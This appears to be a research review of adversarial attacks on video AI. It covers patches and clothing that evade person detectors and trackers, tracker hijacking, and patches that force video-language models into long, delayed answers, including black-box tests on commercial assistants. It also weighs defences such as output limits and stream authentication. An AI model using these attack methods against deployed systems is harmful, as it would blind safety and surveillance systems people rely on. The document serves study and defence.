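Real misses come in clusters because neighbouring frames show nearly the same pose, angle and light. Long runs of misses are therefore more likely than in this calculation, which treats misses as independent. For example, someone might face the camera 70% of the time, when the detector misses 99% of frames, and turn away for the rest, when it misses almost none. The average miss rate is still about 70%, but if each 30-frame stretch falls entirely within one pose, about half of these stretches have no detections, rather than one in 44,000.

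Clustered misses therefore make it easier for an attacker to break a track. They also leave long stretches in which the detector finds the person in nearly every frame, which is enough for a system that needs only one clear sighting. A single average doesn't show whether misses are clustered, so studies also need to report how long the misses last.

A few printed patches keep working while people and cameras move. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a patch on an A4 sheet hid a pedestrian from YOLOv4-tiny, a small detector, for more than two seconds without a break, but only once the approaching car was within four metres. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025), a pattern trained on whole sequences kept the detector's confidence near zero throughout 327 frames of walking, while confidence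 repeatedly jumped back up with older patterns.

Huang and colleagues also tested their clothing on four trackers:

| Tracker | Tracking failures, ordinary clothing | Tracking failures, adversarial clothing | Longest loss, ordinary clothing | Longest loss, adversarial clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 7.69% | 56.72% | 10 frames | 74 frames |
| ByteTrack | 8.46% | 89.46% | 8 frames | 47 frames |
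| QDTrack | 14.62% | 29.23% | 13 frames | 13 frames |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.62% | 6.15% | 6 frames | 8 frames |

DeepSORT and ByteTrack depend heavily on the detector, so they fail when it does. QDTrack relies more on earlier frames, and SiamRPN++ follows a person by matching their image, without a detector. The same clothing can therefore seriously disrupt one tracker and barely affect another.

### Attacking the tracker itself

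In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied a tracker for self-driving cars that keeps a lost object for 60 frames, or two seconds at 30 frames a second. They conclude that an attack on the detector alone would need a success rate above 98%, since even 59 misses out of 60 would leave one detection. But if misses were independent, even a rate of 59 in 60 would produce 60 misses in a row only about 36% of the time.

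Their alternative, tracker hijacking, exploits the way a tracker predicts movement. It estimates each object's speed, predicts where its box will be in the next frame and looks for a detected box that overlaps the prediction. The attack removes the real box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. To choose the sideways shift δ, the attacker solves

maximise over δ: M(box + δ, track), subject to M ≤ λ and overlap(box + δ, patch) ≥ γ

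M measures the mismatch between the false box and the existing track. The attacker wants M to be as large as possible without exceeding λ, the tracker's threshold for rejecting the box. The second condition keeps the false box over the patch, where the attacker has the most control.

The tracker uses the false box and calculates that the object is moving sideways. When the attack stops, the real box no longer overlaps the tracker's prediction. The old track can then keep drifting for up to 60 frames without matching an object, while the real object has to appear in six consecutive frames before it gets a new track.

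On 20 driving clips, the attack needed two or three frames on average to succeed. With three frames, it succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most about 25% for an attack that only removed the box. However, Jia and colleagues selected suitable clips by hand and altered the video digitally. The attack also calculates a new pattern for each frame from the tracker's current state, which a fixed print can't do. In a surveillance system, it would hide someone for only about a fifth of a second, but the system would then treat them as someone new, which is the more lasting damage.

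Later studies focus on this kind of identity error. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) attacks the identities that trackers assign to pedestrians. *PapMOT* does this with printed patches, though its evidence of their physical effect is mainly examples. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) needs no patch. Someone walks a path meant to make the tracker transfer an identity from one person to another, while the detector works normally.

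### Can a patch fool an action classifier?

A patch that hides a person from a detector may not be able to make a video model mistake one action for another. *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments* (2021) fooled video classifiers with patches disguised as viewers' comments scrolling across the screen, but these patches exist only in the digital video.

At least one paper, *Across Viewpoints and Time*, clearly demonstrates an attack with a printed pattern. Researchers attached a printed texture to objects and filmed people using them. The texture made V-JEPA2-L misclassify 28.2% of the videos it had classified correctly. When the model had to predict the next action, the figure was 32.1%.

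To train the texture, the researchers tracked a flat surface on an object through each video and pasted the texture onto it:

x̃ₜ = (1 − Mₜ)·xₜ + Mₜ·Wₜ(δ)

Wₜ(δ) is the texture as it would look from the camera's position in frame t, and Mₜ marks the part that no hand or other object covers. Training first pushes the model's internal features for different videos away from their normal values and towards a shared region. It then lowers the probability of the correct answer, giving more weight to videos where little of the texture is visible.

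Realistic movement in training was essential. In digital tests of action prediction on unseen kitchen videos, the texture fooled three models in 41.1% of cases on average. A version trained in a fixed position at the centre of the picture fooled them in only 6.6%, about the same as a random texture (5.4%). The objective by Kim and colleagues, which makes successive frames look unrelated, reached only 17.4%. That makes sense because a printed texture can't change from frame to frame.

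Printing the texture reduced the attack's success only slightly. When the texture was pasted digitally into comparable real-world videos, its success rates were 25.8% for recognition and 32.4% for prediction, close to the physical results. Strong blur weakened the attack, however, so a cheap camera or fast movement could reduce its success more.

These results assume white-box access, and the researchers optimised a separate texture for each model. They report physical results for only one model, which still answered correctly in most cases. The videos show people handling objects, not walking past a security camera. There seems to be no published test of clothing or a worn patch that makes an action classifier mislabel its wearer's behaviour in footage from a fixed surveillance camera.

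## Are video-language models that watch streams vulnerable too?

An action classifier picks one label from a fixed list, but a video-language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It stops when it produces a special token that ends the answer or reaches a limit set by the operator. An attacker can therefore try to make the answer wrong, or so long that it arrives too late.

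These models also use only a small part of the video. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* that processing every frame would take too much computation, so most systems pick a few frames, often at regular intervals, and compress the features they extract from them. A system that picks 16 frames from a minute of video at 30 frames a second doesn't process the other 1,784. It will probably miss a perturbation that appears in only a few frames, but not one that repeats in every frame.

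Compression is a harder obstacle. Zhu and colleagues tested five models on videos with harmful content and found that the models often missed it, even when it appeared in part of every frame. By removing the compression step, they confirmed that this step was losing the harmful content. An attacker who controls only a corner of the picture therefore needs a pattern that survives compression.

### Delaying a camera stream

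Researchers attacked the speed of camera systems before they turned to video-language models. Many object detectors propose many overlapping boxes and then remove the duplicates, which takes longer when there are more boxes. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Phantom Sponges, an attack that uses a universal perturbation to overload this step with false boxes while preserving the real detections.

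Another attack, SlowTrack, floods the tracker, where false tracks can build up over many frames. It made tracking take 454 times as long on average, but the whole camera pipeline only 28 times as long. If a stage normally takes a share f of the total time and an attack makes it A times slower, the total time grows by a factor of

1 + f(A − 1)

SlowTrack's averages imply that tracking normally took about 6% of the total time. An attack on a single stage can therefore look much more serious than it is for the whole system.

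SlowPerception, a physical attack in the survey, projects its pattern into the scene. The paper reported an average delay of 2.5 seconds and a 97% collision rate in a driving simulator. A later re-evaluation, EVADE, tested four attacks on the duplicate-removal step and found that they didn't transfer between versions or sizes of the YOLO detector. The universal patterns also failed on footage from a different dataset. EVADE concluded that these attacks couldn't push the step past a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds on a graphics card, because the detector limits the number of boxes.

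A language model may leave more room for delay, since its answer can grow to whatever length the operator allows.

### How VidDoS produces long answers

*VIDDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trains a single patch to make a video-language model write long answers. The attacker computes the patch in advance on public videos, with full access to the model, then pastes it into the same place in every frame, usually the bottom-right corner.

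The training loss has three parts. The first raises the probability that the model writes a particular long, repetitive text. It uses the probability the model gives each token of that text when provided with the earlier ones, and it weights the first few tokens more heavily because they set the direction of the rest of the answer. The second lowers the probability that the answer begins with "yes", "no" or the end token. The third makes the end token less likely throughout the opening tokens.

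Tang and colleagues tested the patch on three open models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. They asked the models questions that called for short answers, such as whether a driver needed to take over, and capped each answer at 512 tokens. The table shows the average number of output tokens without and with the patch.

| Model | BDDX (driving) | D²-City (dashcams) | VideoSimpleQA (general video) |
|---|---|---|---|
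| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.0 → 394.6 | 2.0 → 254.8 | 29.0 → 169.6 |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 2.0 → 411.5 | 2.0 → 233.6 | 30.7 → 462.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 28.4 → 333.5 | 3.0 → 163.8 | 89.4 → 352.2 |

On BDDX, Qwen3-VL took 15.57 seconds to answer instead of 0.16, about 97 times as long. Tang and colleagues describe the increase as "more than 15×", but they seem to have treated the 15.41 extra seconds as a ratio.

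Tang and colleagues also changed one part of the attack at a time, using Qwen3-VL on BDDX. With the standard patch, 96 pixels square, the model produced 172.6 tokens. It produced 94.5 with a 48-pixel patch and 307.8 with a 224-pixel patch. Placing the patch at random positions reduced the output to 104.2 tokens. When the model read 8 frames instead of 16, the output rose to 371.4. They suggest that the model relies more on the patch when it has less other information, but they didn't test this explanation.

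The loss term that rewards long text produced 58.2 tokens on its own. Leaving out the penalty on short answers reduced the output from 172.6 to 134.7 tokens, while leaving out the last term, which discourages the end token, reduced it only to 169.2. The last term therefore contributed little, although the researchers describe both drops as significant.

Noise limited to small pixel changes had no effect, leaving the output at 2.0 tokens. Tang and colleagues argue that video models filter out such noise when they pool features over time. That may be true of their noise, but the *CAVALRY-V* experiments described below show that small changes can still make video-language models give worse answers.

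The comparison with older attacks is also weak evidence for the filtering explanation. One of them, Verbose Images, made answers about still images roughly eight times as long in its original tests, but Tang and colleagues' video version did no better than random noise. On VideoSimpleQA with LLaVA-NeXT-Video, for example, both produced 96.25 tokens. The adapted attack may have worked poorly regardless of pooling.

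### How reliable are the VidDoS results?

The paper's main attack replaces part of the picture with an unrestricted pattern that an operator watching the video could see, even though the paper describes a perturbation that people won't notice and defines a limit on pixel changes. The version with small changes failed.

Several of the numbers also conflict. For what looks like the same model and dataset, Qwen3-VL on BDDX, Tang and colleagues report outputs of 394.6 tokens in the main test, 172.6 in the tests of individual parts and 487.25 in a test of randomness in the model's word choice, all with that randomness turned off. Differences in patch size or frame count could explain the gaps, but the researchers don't say so. They also give LLaVA-NeXT-Video's output on BDDX as 333.5 tokens in one place and the full 512 in another.

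The comparison with clean video is also inconsistent. With random noise, Qwen3-VL wrote 86.8 tokens on VideoSimpleQA, which is listed as 1.16 times the clean length. But the clean length in the same table is 28.95 tokens, which would make the ratio about 3. The clean baseline may have changed between tests. The patch produces much longer answers in every version of the driving results, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

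The patch is also universal only for footage similar to its training videos. When Tang and colleagues trained it on BDDX and used it on D²-City, another driving collection, LLaVA-NeXT-Video generated 486.55 tokens on average. On VideoSimpleQA, the same patch produced only 63 tokens, below the model's listed average of 89.4 without an attack, so it apparently didn't lengthen the answers.

Tang and colleagues computed each patch with white-box access and reported no results on models other than the one the patch was trained on. An attacker without that access would have to rely on transfer from another model, which often fails between video classifiers. They also added the patch digitally, so they avoided the distance, angle and lighting problems of printed patches.

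### How delays build up

The danger to a live system depends partly on what it does with new requests while the model is still writing. Tang and colleagues simulated a driving assistant that answers every request in order and can't start on one until it has finished the last. The delay of request t is

τ(t) = T(t) + max[0, τ(t − 1) − Δt]

T is the time the model takes to write the answer, and Δt is the time between requests. The second term is the wait for the previous answer to finish.

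Suppose the system sends a request every second and each answer takes 10 seconds. The second request waits 9 seconds for the first to finish and then takes another 10, for a delay of 19 seconds. The third answer arrives 28 seconds after its request. By the 60th request, sent about a minute after the first, the delay reaches 541 seconds, or about nine minutes.

The delay also outlasts the attack. If the patch disappears after the third request and answers go back to taking 0.16 seconds, the system catches up by only 0.84 seconds with each new request, so it needs about another half minute to clear the queue.

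Such a queue is a design choice, though. A system that discards old requests and always processes the newest frames would keep its delay near 10 seconds, but it would answer only about once every 10 seconds. That would still be too slow for an urgent warning. Tang and colleagues assume that a driver needs 2.72 seconds to regain control, which adds to the model's delay.

Some parts of the simulation are realistic. *Don't Pause* (2026), which proposes a model that can watch and write at the same time, says that current online video-language models in effect pause the video until they finish an answer. But a real system may have a time limit or an emergency function that doesn't depend on the language model.

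### What would a shorter output limit do?

The VidDoS results depend heavily on the 512-token limit. With that limit, a normal two-token answer can become at most 256 times as long, and the largest increase Tang and colleagues report is 255.72 times. As Gu and colleagues point out in their survey, when an attack reaches the limit, the reported factor depends on the system's settings as much as on the attack.

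Each extra token took Qwen3-VL about 39 milliseconds in the BDDX test. At that speed, these limits would have the following effect:

| Output limit | Longest answer time |
|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 20.2 seconds |
| 128 tokens | 5.1 seconds |
| 23 tokens | 0.98 seconds |
| 5 tokens | 0.28 seconds |

With one request a second, a limit of 23 tokens or fewer per answer would prevent a queue, and 5 tokens should be plenty for a yes-or-no question. A token limit works much better than a limit on the number of boxes a detector outputs, because the detector has already done the slow work of comparing boxes by the time its limit applies. In a language model, each token the limit prevents saves one step of computation.

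A token limit doesn't make the answer correct. The attacked model would probably fill its five tokens with the start of the attacker's text. That answer would be useless, but it would arrive on time, and the system could recognise it as invalid and switch to a fallback. A limit this short would also cut off open-ended descriptions, such as LLaVA-NeXT-Video's 89.4-token answers, even without an attack.

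The operator could instead limit repetition in the model's answers. *ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this against a delay attack on still images. Making repeated tokens less likely shortened the attacked answers by 45% for Qwen3-VL and 66% for InternVL3, but it also changed 94 of 100 normal answers for Qwen3-VL and 51 of 100 for InternVL3. Stopping the model when at least 30% of the four-token sequences in the last 128 tokens were repeats shortened the attacked answers by 27% for Qwen3-VL and 36% for InternVL3.

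Neither test included VidDoS, which is also meant to make the model's answers repeat. This kind of check would be too slow for a system that needs an answer every second, because Qwen3-VL would need about five seconds to write 128 tokens at the speed above.

### Making the answers wrong

*CAVALRY-V* uses small pixel changes to make a model's answers less accurate. Its generator creates a perturbation from each frame, with a budget of 16, without computing gradients during the attack. However, the attacker needs access to the digital feed.

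The researchers trained the generator on a small surrogate, InternVL-2.5-1B. One term in the loss lowers the probability of the correct answer, and two others push the visual features away from their normal values. Training began with image-caption pairs from a collection of 400 million and moved on to questions about images and then video. The generator still processes frames individually, but training on several frames from the same video helps it produce perturbations that follow the motion.

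The main test used MMBench-Video, a benchmark of videos lasting from 30 seconds to 6 minutes. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 3. The table compares the generator with X-Transfer, an existing attack that adds the same pattern to every frame. None of the tested models served as the generator's surrogate.

| Model | Clean video | X-Transfer | *CAVALRY-V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.42 |
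| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.70 |

The researchers highlight that the generator beat the next-best attack by 11.1% on Gemini and 5.9% on GPT-4.1 Mini. The models' scores themselves fell by 12.6% for Gemini and 9.6% for GPT-4.1 Mini, and both models still performed close to their normal level. The comparison leaves out random noise of the same strength, so some of the loss may come from ordinary damage to the picture.

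Across all seven models in the study, X-Transfer lowered scores by 79% as much as the generator did, on average. An attacker who only wants to lower accuracy would gain little from adapting the perturbation to each frame, much as with the Atari-playing programs. The generator was less effective on questions that didn't depend on the video. In one example, the attacked model mistook a Mercedes-Benz for a Fiat but still correctly explained non-Newtonian fluids, which it could do from general knowledge.

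### One pattern with different answers for different scenes

A fixed perturbation can also produce answers that depend on the scene. In *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a single border or set of corner patches to trigger a different chosen answer for each kind of image. For example, a driving model could be made to answer "accelerate" at a red light and "merge" in another type of road scene.

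The method relies on two effects. The perturbation moves the features of all the images into an unusual region, and the remaining differences between the images then push them towards different answers. If φ is the model's image encoder, the features are approximately

φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(δ) + J·x

The first term is the same for every image. J describes how the encoder responds to small changes around the perturbation, so the second term depends on the scene. The researchers use this equation to explain the effect, but they note that it becomes less accurate for larger inputs.

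Similar scenes are harder to separate. Suppose two frames differ by 10 units and the attacker's two answers require features that are 50 units apart. The perturbation must then make the encoder stretch the difference fivefold. If the encoder can stretch it at most fourfold, no perturbation will work. This could make the attack difficult on a fixed security camera, where most frames look alike.

On test images from ImageNet, the border made Qwen2.5-VL give the exact chosen answer 93% of the time with two answers, 66% with five and 31% with nine. Li and colleagues also used frames from driving and robot videos, where success averaged 62% across three models with five driving answers and 72% with two robot answers. InternVL3 gave the chosen answers on all the driving frames used for training, but on only 61% of the test frames. The researchers used just 50 training images and attribute the gap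 to overfitting.

These results qualify the earlier case for reactive attacks, since a fixed pattern can sometimes produce different outputs in different scenes. But the model processed each frame separately, without sampling, pooling or memory. The tests were also digital and white-box. They don't show whether the method would work on a model that combines frames from a live stream.

### Commercial models and streaming assistants

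In the most recent test on commercial systems, Xing and colleagues used an attack that makes answers about still images longer. The attack requires access only to the finished answer. It first tests small patches and keeps those that produce long answers, then makes the best patch fainter while checking that the answer stays long.

With at most 500 queries for each service, they obtained these increases:

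| Service | Increase in answer length | Response time compared with clean images |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 81.5% | 2.25 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.4% | 1.82 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.6% | 2.29 times |

The increases are far smaller than those for VidDoS, but the attacker had no access to the models' internals. Puzzlingly, response times rose more than answer lengths. If writing time were proportional to length, Claude's responses would take at most 1.38 times as long, not 2.29 times. Xing and colleagues randomised the order of clean and attacked requests, which should reduce the influence of changing server load, but they don't explain the remaining difference.

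The attack optimises a patch for each image, so it isn't universal and is too slow for changing video. It also succeeds less often on larger models. Within 500 queries, it reached the output limit for 92.3% of images on the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL but only 35.6% on the 32-billion-parameter version. VidDoS has been tested only on models near the small end of this range.

No one seems to have published a test of a universal delay attack on a commercial model's video input or on an assistant built to watch a stream continuously. The effect on such an assistant could depend heavily on its design. *LiveStarPro* (2026) describes an early system, VideoLLM-online, that uses the end token to control when it stays silent. VidDoS makes that token less likely, so a similar patch might cause such an assistant to talk when it should stay silent.

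Other designs could limit the damage. *Proact-VL* (2026) gives short replies to small pieces of video, because earlier assistants tended to give long, slow answers. In *Em-Garde* (2026), a lightweight model detects relevant events, while the slower interpretation of the user's request happens outside the streaming loop. An attacker might have to fool the lightweight model before the language model wrote anything, although a patch that triggered constant false alerts could still make the language model run unnecessarily.

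## How realistic are these attacks on deployed video analytics?

Most of the results so far come from models that researchers ran themselves, on footage they chose. Someone attacking a deployed system also has to reach the video feed or the scene, guess which model is in use, avoid notice, and get past any other checks on the model's output.

### A live test on a small network

Xie and colleagues seem to have run the most complete streaming test of a universal video perturbation. They built a small local network in which one computer stood in for a camera and sent video to a second, which acted as the server. A third computer, acting as the attacker, intercepted the stream, added U3D noise and forwarded the result. This was possible because the stream was unencrypted.

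One test used ten videos, five from UCF101 for action classification and five from UCF-Crime for anomaly detection, and streamed each one ten times with a different noise pattern. The attack succeeded in 44 of 50 classification trials and 49 of 50 anomaly-detection trials. In one video of a road accident, the anomaly score normally has three peaks that would set off an alarm, but with the noise added it stayed near zero throughout.

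Processing a UCF101 frame took 0.014 to 0.017 seconds, about half the time available at 30 frames a second. Adding the noise took only 0.004 to 0.005 seconds of this, and decoding and re-encoding the video took the rest. However, a full-HD frame has 27 times as many pixels, so if processing time grew in proportion, each frame would take about 0.4 seconds on the same computers, which is too slow for live video. Xie and colleagues suggest using faster hardware for the encoding, which would probably solve this problem.

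The 50 trials for each task cover only five scenes, so all six classification failures could have come from one difficult video. Xie and colleagues computed the patterns on C3D but don't say which model ran on the server when they describe the test. If it was also C3D, the test didn't measure whether the patterns transfer to other models.

The test also involved no commercial software, real camera or operator watching the screen. It shows that an attacker with access to an unencrypted stream can add the noise in time and that the noise still works afterwards, but not whether it would fool a security company's product.

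### Who can reach the feed?

Xie and colleagues cite survey work that found 4.6 million unencrypted cameras exposed to the network, but they note that nobody has disclosed what share of all cameras this is. The number is also a poor guide to how many systems an attacker could perturb, because seeing a camera's picture from outside is easier than changing the picture its server receives. To change it, the attacker must control the camera or the server, or have a position between them. Both Li and colleagues and Xie and colleagues assume this access.

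Whether an attack on the video stream works also depends on where the model runs. Some manufacturers put AI chips inside the camera, while others send the video elsewhere for analysis, according to the technology news site ForkLog. If the camera analyses its own picture, a change to the outgoing stream comes too late to affect the result, though it could still mislead a second model at a central hub that combines several feeds.

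Xie and colleagues recommend encrypting the stream. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the video, and authentication lets the server check that the data came from the camera unchanged. Typically, the camera uses a secret key to compute a short code from each piece of data, and the server checks the code with its own key. Changing a single pixel value by one step makes the check fail, so keeping the perturbation small doesn't help the attacker. The code also has to cover the time or a sequence number, because otherwise genuine old footage would pass the check.

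Xie and colleagues also suggest adding a watermark to the video and checking whether it is still intact. The watermark would have to break when someone adds faint noise but survive the system's own compression, which may be hard to achieve.

None of these measures stops malicious software that alters the picture inside the camera before the camera computes the code, or on the server after the check. They also don't stop attacks that use light or printed patterns, because the camera authenticates a picture that already contains the attack.

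### Why not replay old footage?

An attacker who can alter every frame can also replace the whole feed with an earlier recording of the same scene. This requires no knowledge of the model and no surrogate, and it would work on any classifier.

Xie and colleagues argue that security staff would notice if an attacker replaced the live video with old footage. The attacker doesn't know what will happen next, and defeating a car park's surveillance for a long time would require replacing the video almost continuously. The old footage would soon clash with the real cars, people and weather. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because it leaves the real scene in the picture.

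This argument is good when an attack lasts days or weeks, but weak when it is short. Someone who wants to hide ten minutes at night needs only ten minutes of matching footage, and a recent recording would probably show the same parked cars and weather.

The reply also depends on somebody watching. But a guard attentive enough to notice that a parked car has vanished would probably also notice a burglary, which U3D leaves visible. If nobody is watching, footage that clashes with the weather may not matter. The perturbation's advantage is therefore greatest when staff look at the screens often enough to notice old footage but rely on software to find the important events. That may describe many control rooms, since Li and colleagues note that watching many feeds is exhausting.

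If the system records the altered feed, a replay hides the burglary from investigators who later watch the recording, whereas a perturbation attack leaves it visible.

Two people defeated a Shanghai tax office's face recognition system and collected $77 million through false invoices, in a scheme that began in 2018, according to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities. They gave the system generated video in place of the live camera picture, according to PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*. AVID files the case under "adversarial example", but nothing in either account suggests that the attackers computed a perturbation.

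The case supports the replay objection only in part. The fraudsters supplied their own video to an identity check and knew what it had to show, whereas an attacker on a security camera has to match a scene that other people can see. Replacing the video remains an active concern for identity checks. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that a security team at the biometrics firm iProov passed such checks with deepfake video in a test environment.

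### Guessing the model inside a product

Many of the high success rates in the research depend on white-box access. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that an attacker with that much access usually has easier options. For example, editing a patient's record would be a simpler way to change a diagnosis than perturbing a medical scan.

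Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which the attack success rate fell from 100% with full knowledge of the model to 33% or less with partial knowledge under realistic conditions. Old perturbations also become less reliable if a company retrains its model every few months. But an attacker may be able to guess which public network the company started from.

The best test of this problem on real products was done on cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested printed stickers designed to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs. They reproduced the three published attacks of this type that had transferred between models in the physical world, and computed each one on two surrogate detectors. They then drove four recent car models from popular brands towards the signs.

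Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which gave five combinations of car and sign. With three attacks and two surrogates, there were 30 combinations in all, and Wang and colleagues tested each three times:

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful combinations on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
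| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best published result failed completely, even though its paper had reported success against a commercial car. Transfer between research models therefore did not reliably predict transfer to these products.

The two successful attacks both hid a stop sign from the same car, and both worked in all three runs, so an attacker who can test a product beforehand might find a weakness that works every time. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), also reported consistently fooling a commercial car under real driving conditions.

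The test was limited to cars driving at 5 miles an hour on a rooftop car park in bright sunshine. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, which gives it many chances to recognise the sign. A faster car would have fewer chances, so the stickers might work better.

### Evidence from surveillance products

There is much less evidence about commercial surveillance software. In August 2026, a project called noRecognition attracted attention for patterns meant to confuse the cameras of Flock, a US surveillance company. According to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, the project's creator developed the patterns by automated trial and error, and his material gives few technical details. Without a measured success rate or a comparison with ordinary patterns, it's hard to tell how well these work.

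PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes an authorised exercise in which security researchers at MITRE, a US non-profit, carried out a physical attack on a commercial face identification service. Identifying a face is a different task from recognising events in a continuous stream. There seems to be no published test of a universal video perturbation, digital or physical, on a commercial surveillance product.

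Digital tests can't show whether a physical attack would work. The survey *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022) points out that faint perturbations spread over a whole image are hard for a camera to capture clearly. U3D is this kind of perturbation, so its streaming results apply only to an attacker who can alter the video feed itself.

### What happens after the model answers

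Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that research often studies models in isolation, even though companies use them in longer pipelines.

Wang and colleagues showed each of four commercial cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four still had the sign in memory. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must work whenever the car could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once. If each attack succeeds in half of the frames, the hiding attack can fail completely while the false-sign attack succeeds.

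When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, some hiding attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with white-box access. But memory doesn't explain all the failed attacks on the commercial cars. The stickers fooled only one car, which had this kind of memory for stop signs, and no attack worked on the one car without it.

A surveillance system can use the same principle by keeping an alarm on after a single detection until someone clears it. This would help against printed clothing, which rarely hides a person in every frame. It would help less against an attack like the one in the road-accident video, where the anomaly score never rose high enough to trigger the alarm.

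Li and colleagues suggest checking whether the model's labels make sense in context. An operator watching a baseball game would be suspicious if the system reported that the batter was applying make-up. Software could make a similar check by recognising objects separately and comparing them with the reported action, since a football fits with kicking but a make-up kit doesn't. It could also look for sudden changes in the label. Li and colleagues hadn't tested these defences, and they expected single-frame checks to work less well for gestures, because one frame may not show which way a hand is moving.

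Raff and colleagues recommend that people check a random sample of predictions. This would almost certainly expose U3D, which raised C3D's error rate on UCF101 clips from about 14% to more than 80% in tests by Xie and colleagues. The dual-purpose perturbation by Li and colleagues is much harder to detect this way. It raises the error rate on clips outside the target class from about 8% to 12%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample of 100 clips.

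An attack that keeps an anomaly score near zero would also be hard to catch with random checks, because most surveillance footage shows nothing unusual and a low score is usually correct. The operator could instead occasionally stage a harmless test event and see whether the alarm goes off.

### Have attackers used these methods?

In the best-known search for real cases, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, 2023) looked through the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. They found no incident that resulted from adversarial examples or from attackers computing gradients.

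They also examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector had been unsure about during July 2022. This detector analyses images of web pages to identify fakes. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy, summarise the result. Among 4,600 uncertain samples, Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 adversarial ones, and the attackers had made these by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring images. (In their own presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues give the number of uncertain samples as about 9,000.)

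Vassilev and colleagues also describe attacks on face recognition. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including some that used masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. In a later case, US prosecutors said a man had used wigs to get false driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

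Later work on other systems reaches similar conclusions. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight prominent cases that others had presented as practical or real-world attacks on machine learning, and the Shanghai tax fraud was the only one in which criminals had stolen money. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. It describes simple perturbations that require no knowledge of the model as more practical. In video, the nearest equivalent is procedural noise with random settings.

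The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that attackers don't use video perturbations. A successful attack would look like an ordinary missed detection, so few operators would have reason to examine the pixels. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients. Visible methods, such as patterned clothing or a flickering lamp, would be more likely to leave witnesses or recognisable footage.

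In 2026, a claim circulated that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had ordered audits of AI surveillance systems because of an attack called "pixel blindness". Tech Jacks Solutions' *Unverified Claim* (2026) found no such order in CISA's published directives and no verified mention of the technique in the research literature.

### Cheaper ways to avoid recognition

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the method that achieves their aim with the fewest resources. Someone who only wants to avoid face recognition could wear a mask, which requires no surrogate model and works on cameras from any manufacturer. A mask doesn't hide the wearer from a person detector or disguise an action, but many offenders may care only about hiding their identity.

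Covering the lens defeats every model that analyzes the camera's video, but the picture disappears, so software or an operator can raise an alarm. A perturbation can make the analysis fail while the picture still looks normal, which neither a mask nor a covered lens can do.

Printed patterns lose part of this advantage because people can see them. Raff and colleagues point out that a hat sticker meant to defeat face recognition signals that the wearer has something to hide, so it may attract more attention than an ordinary hat. Universal flicker has a similar problem when people are present.

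Computing a perturbation is rarely the main obstacle, since U3D's settings took only minutes to find. Getting access to the feed, keeping it and learning enough about the system are likely to take much more money and effort, but research papers seldom measure this. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

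### When is a robust model worth its cost?

Defenders have to consider costs too. Raff and colleagues compare the expected cost of errors for a normal model and for a robust one, which resists attacks better but is less accurate. The two are equal when

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

A is the normal model's accuracy, z is the accuracy lost through robust training, and p is the share of predictions under attack. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. The equation assumes that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model makes no more errors under attack than at other times. If both kinds of error cost the same, it simplifies to

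A·p = z

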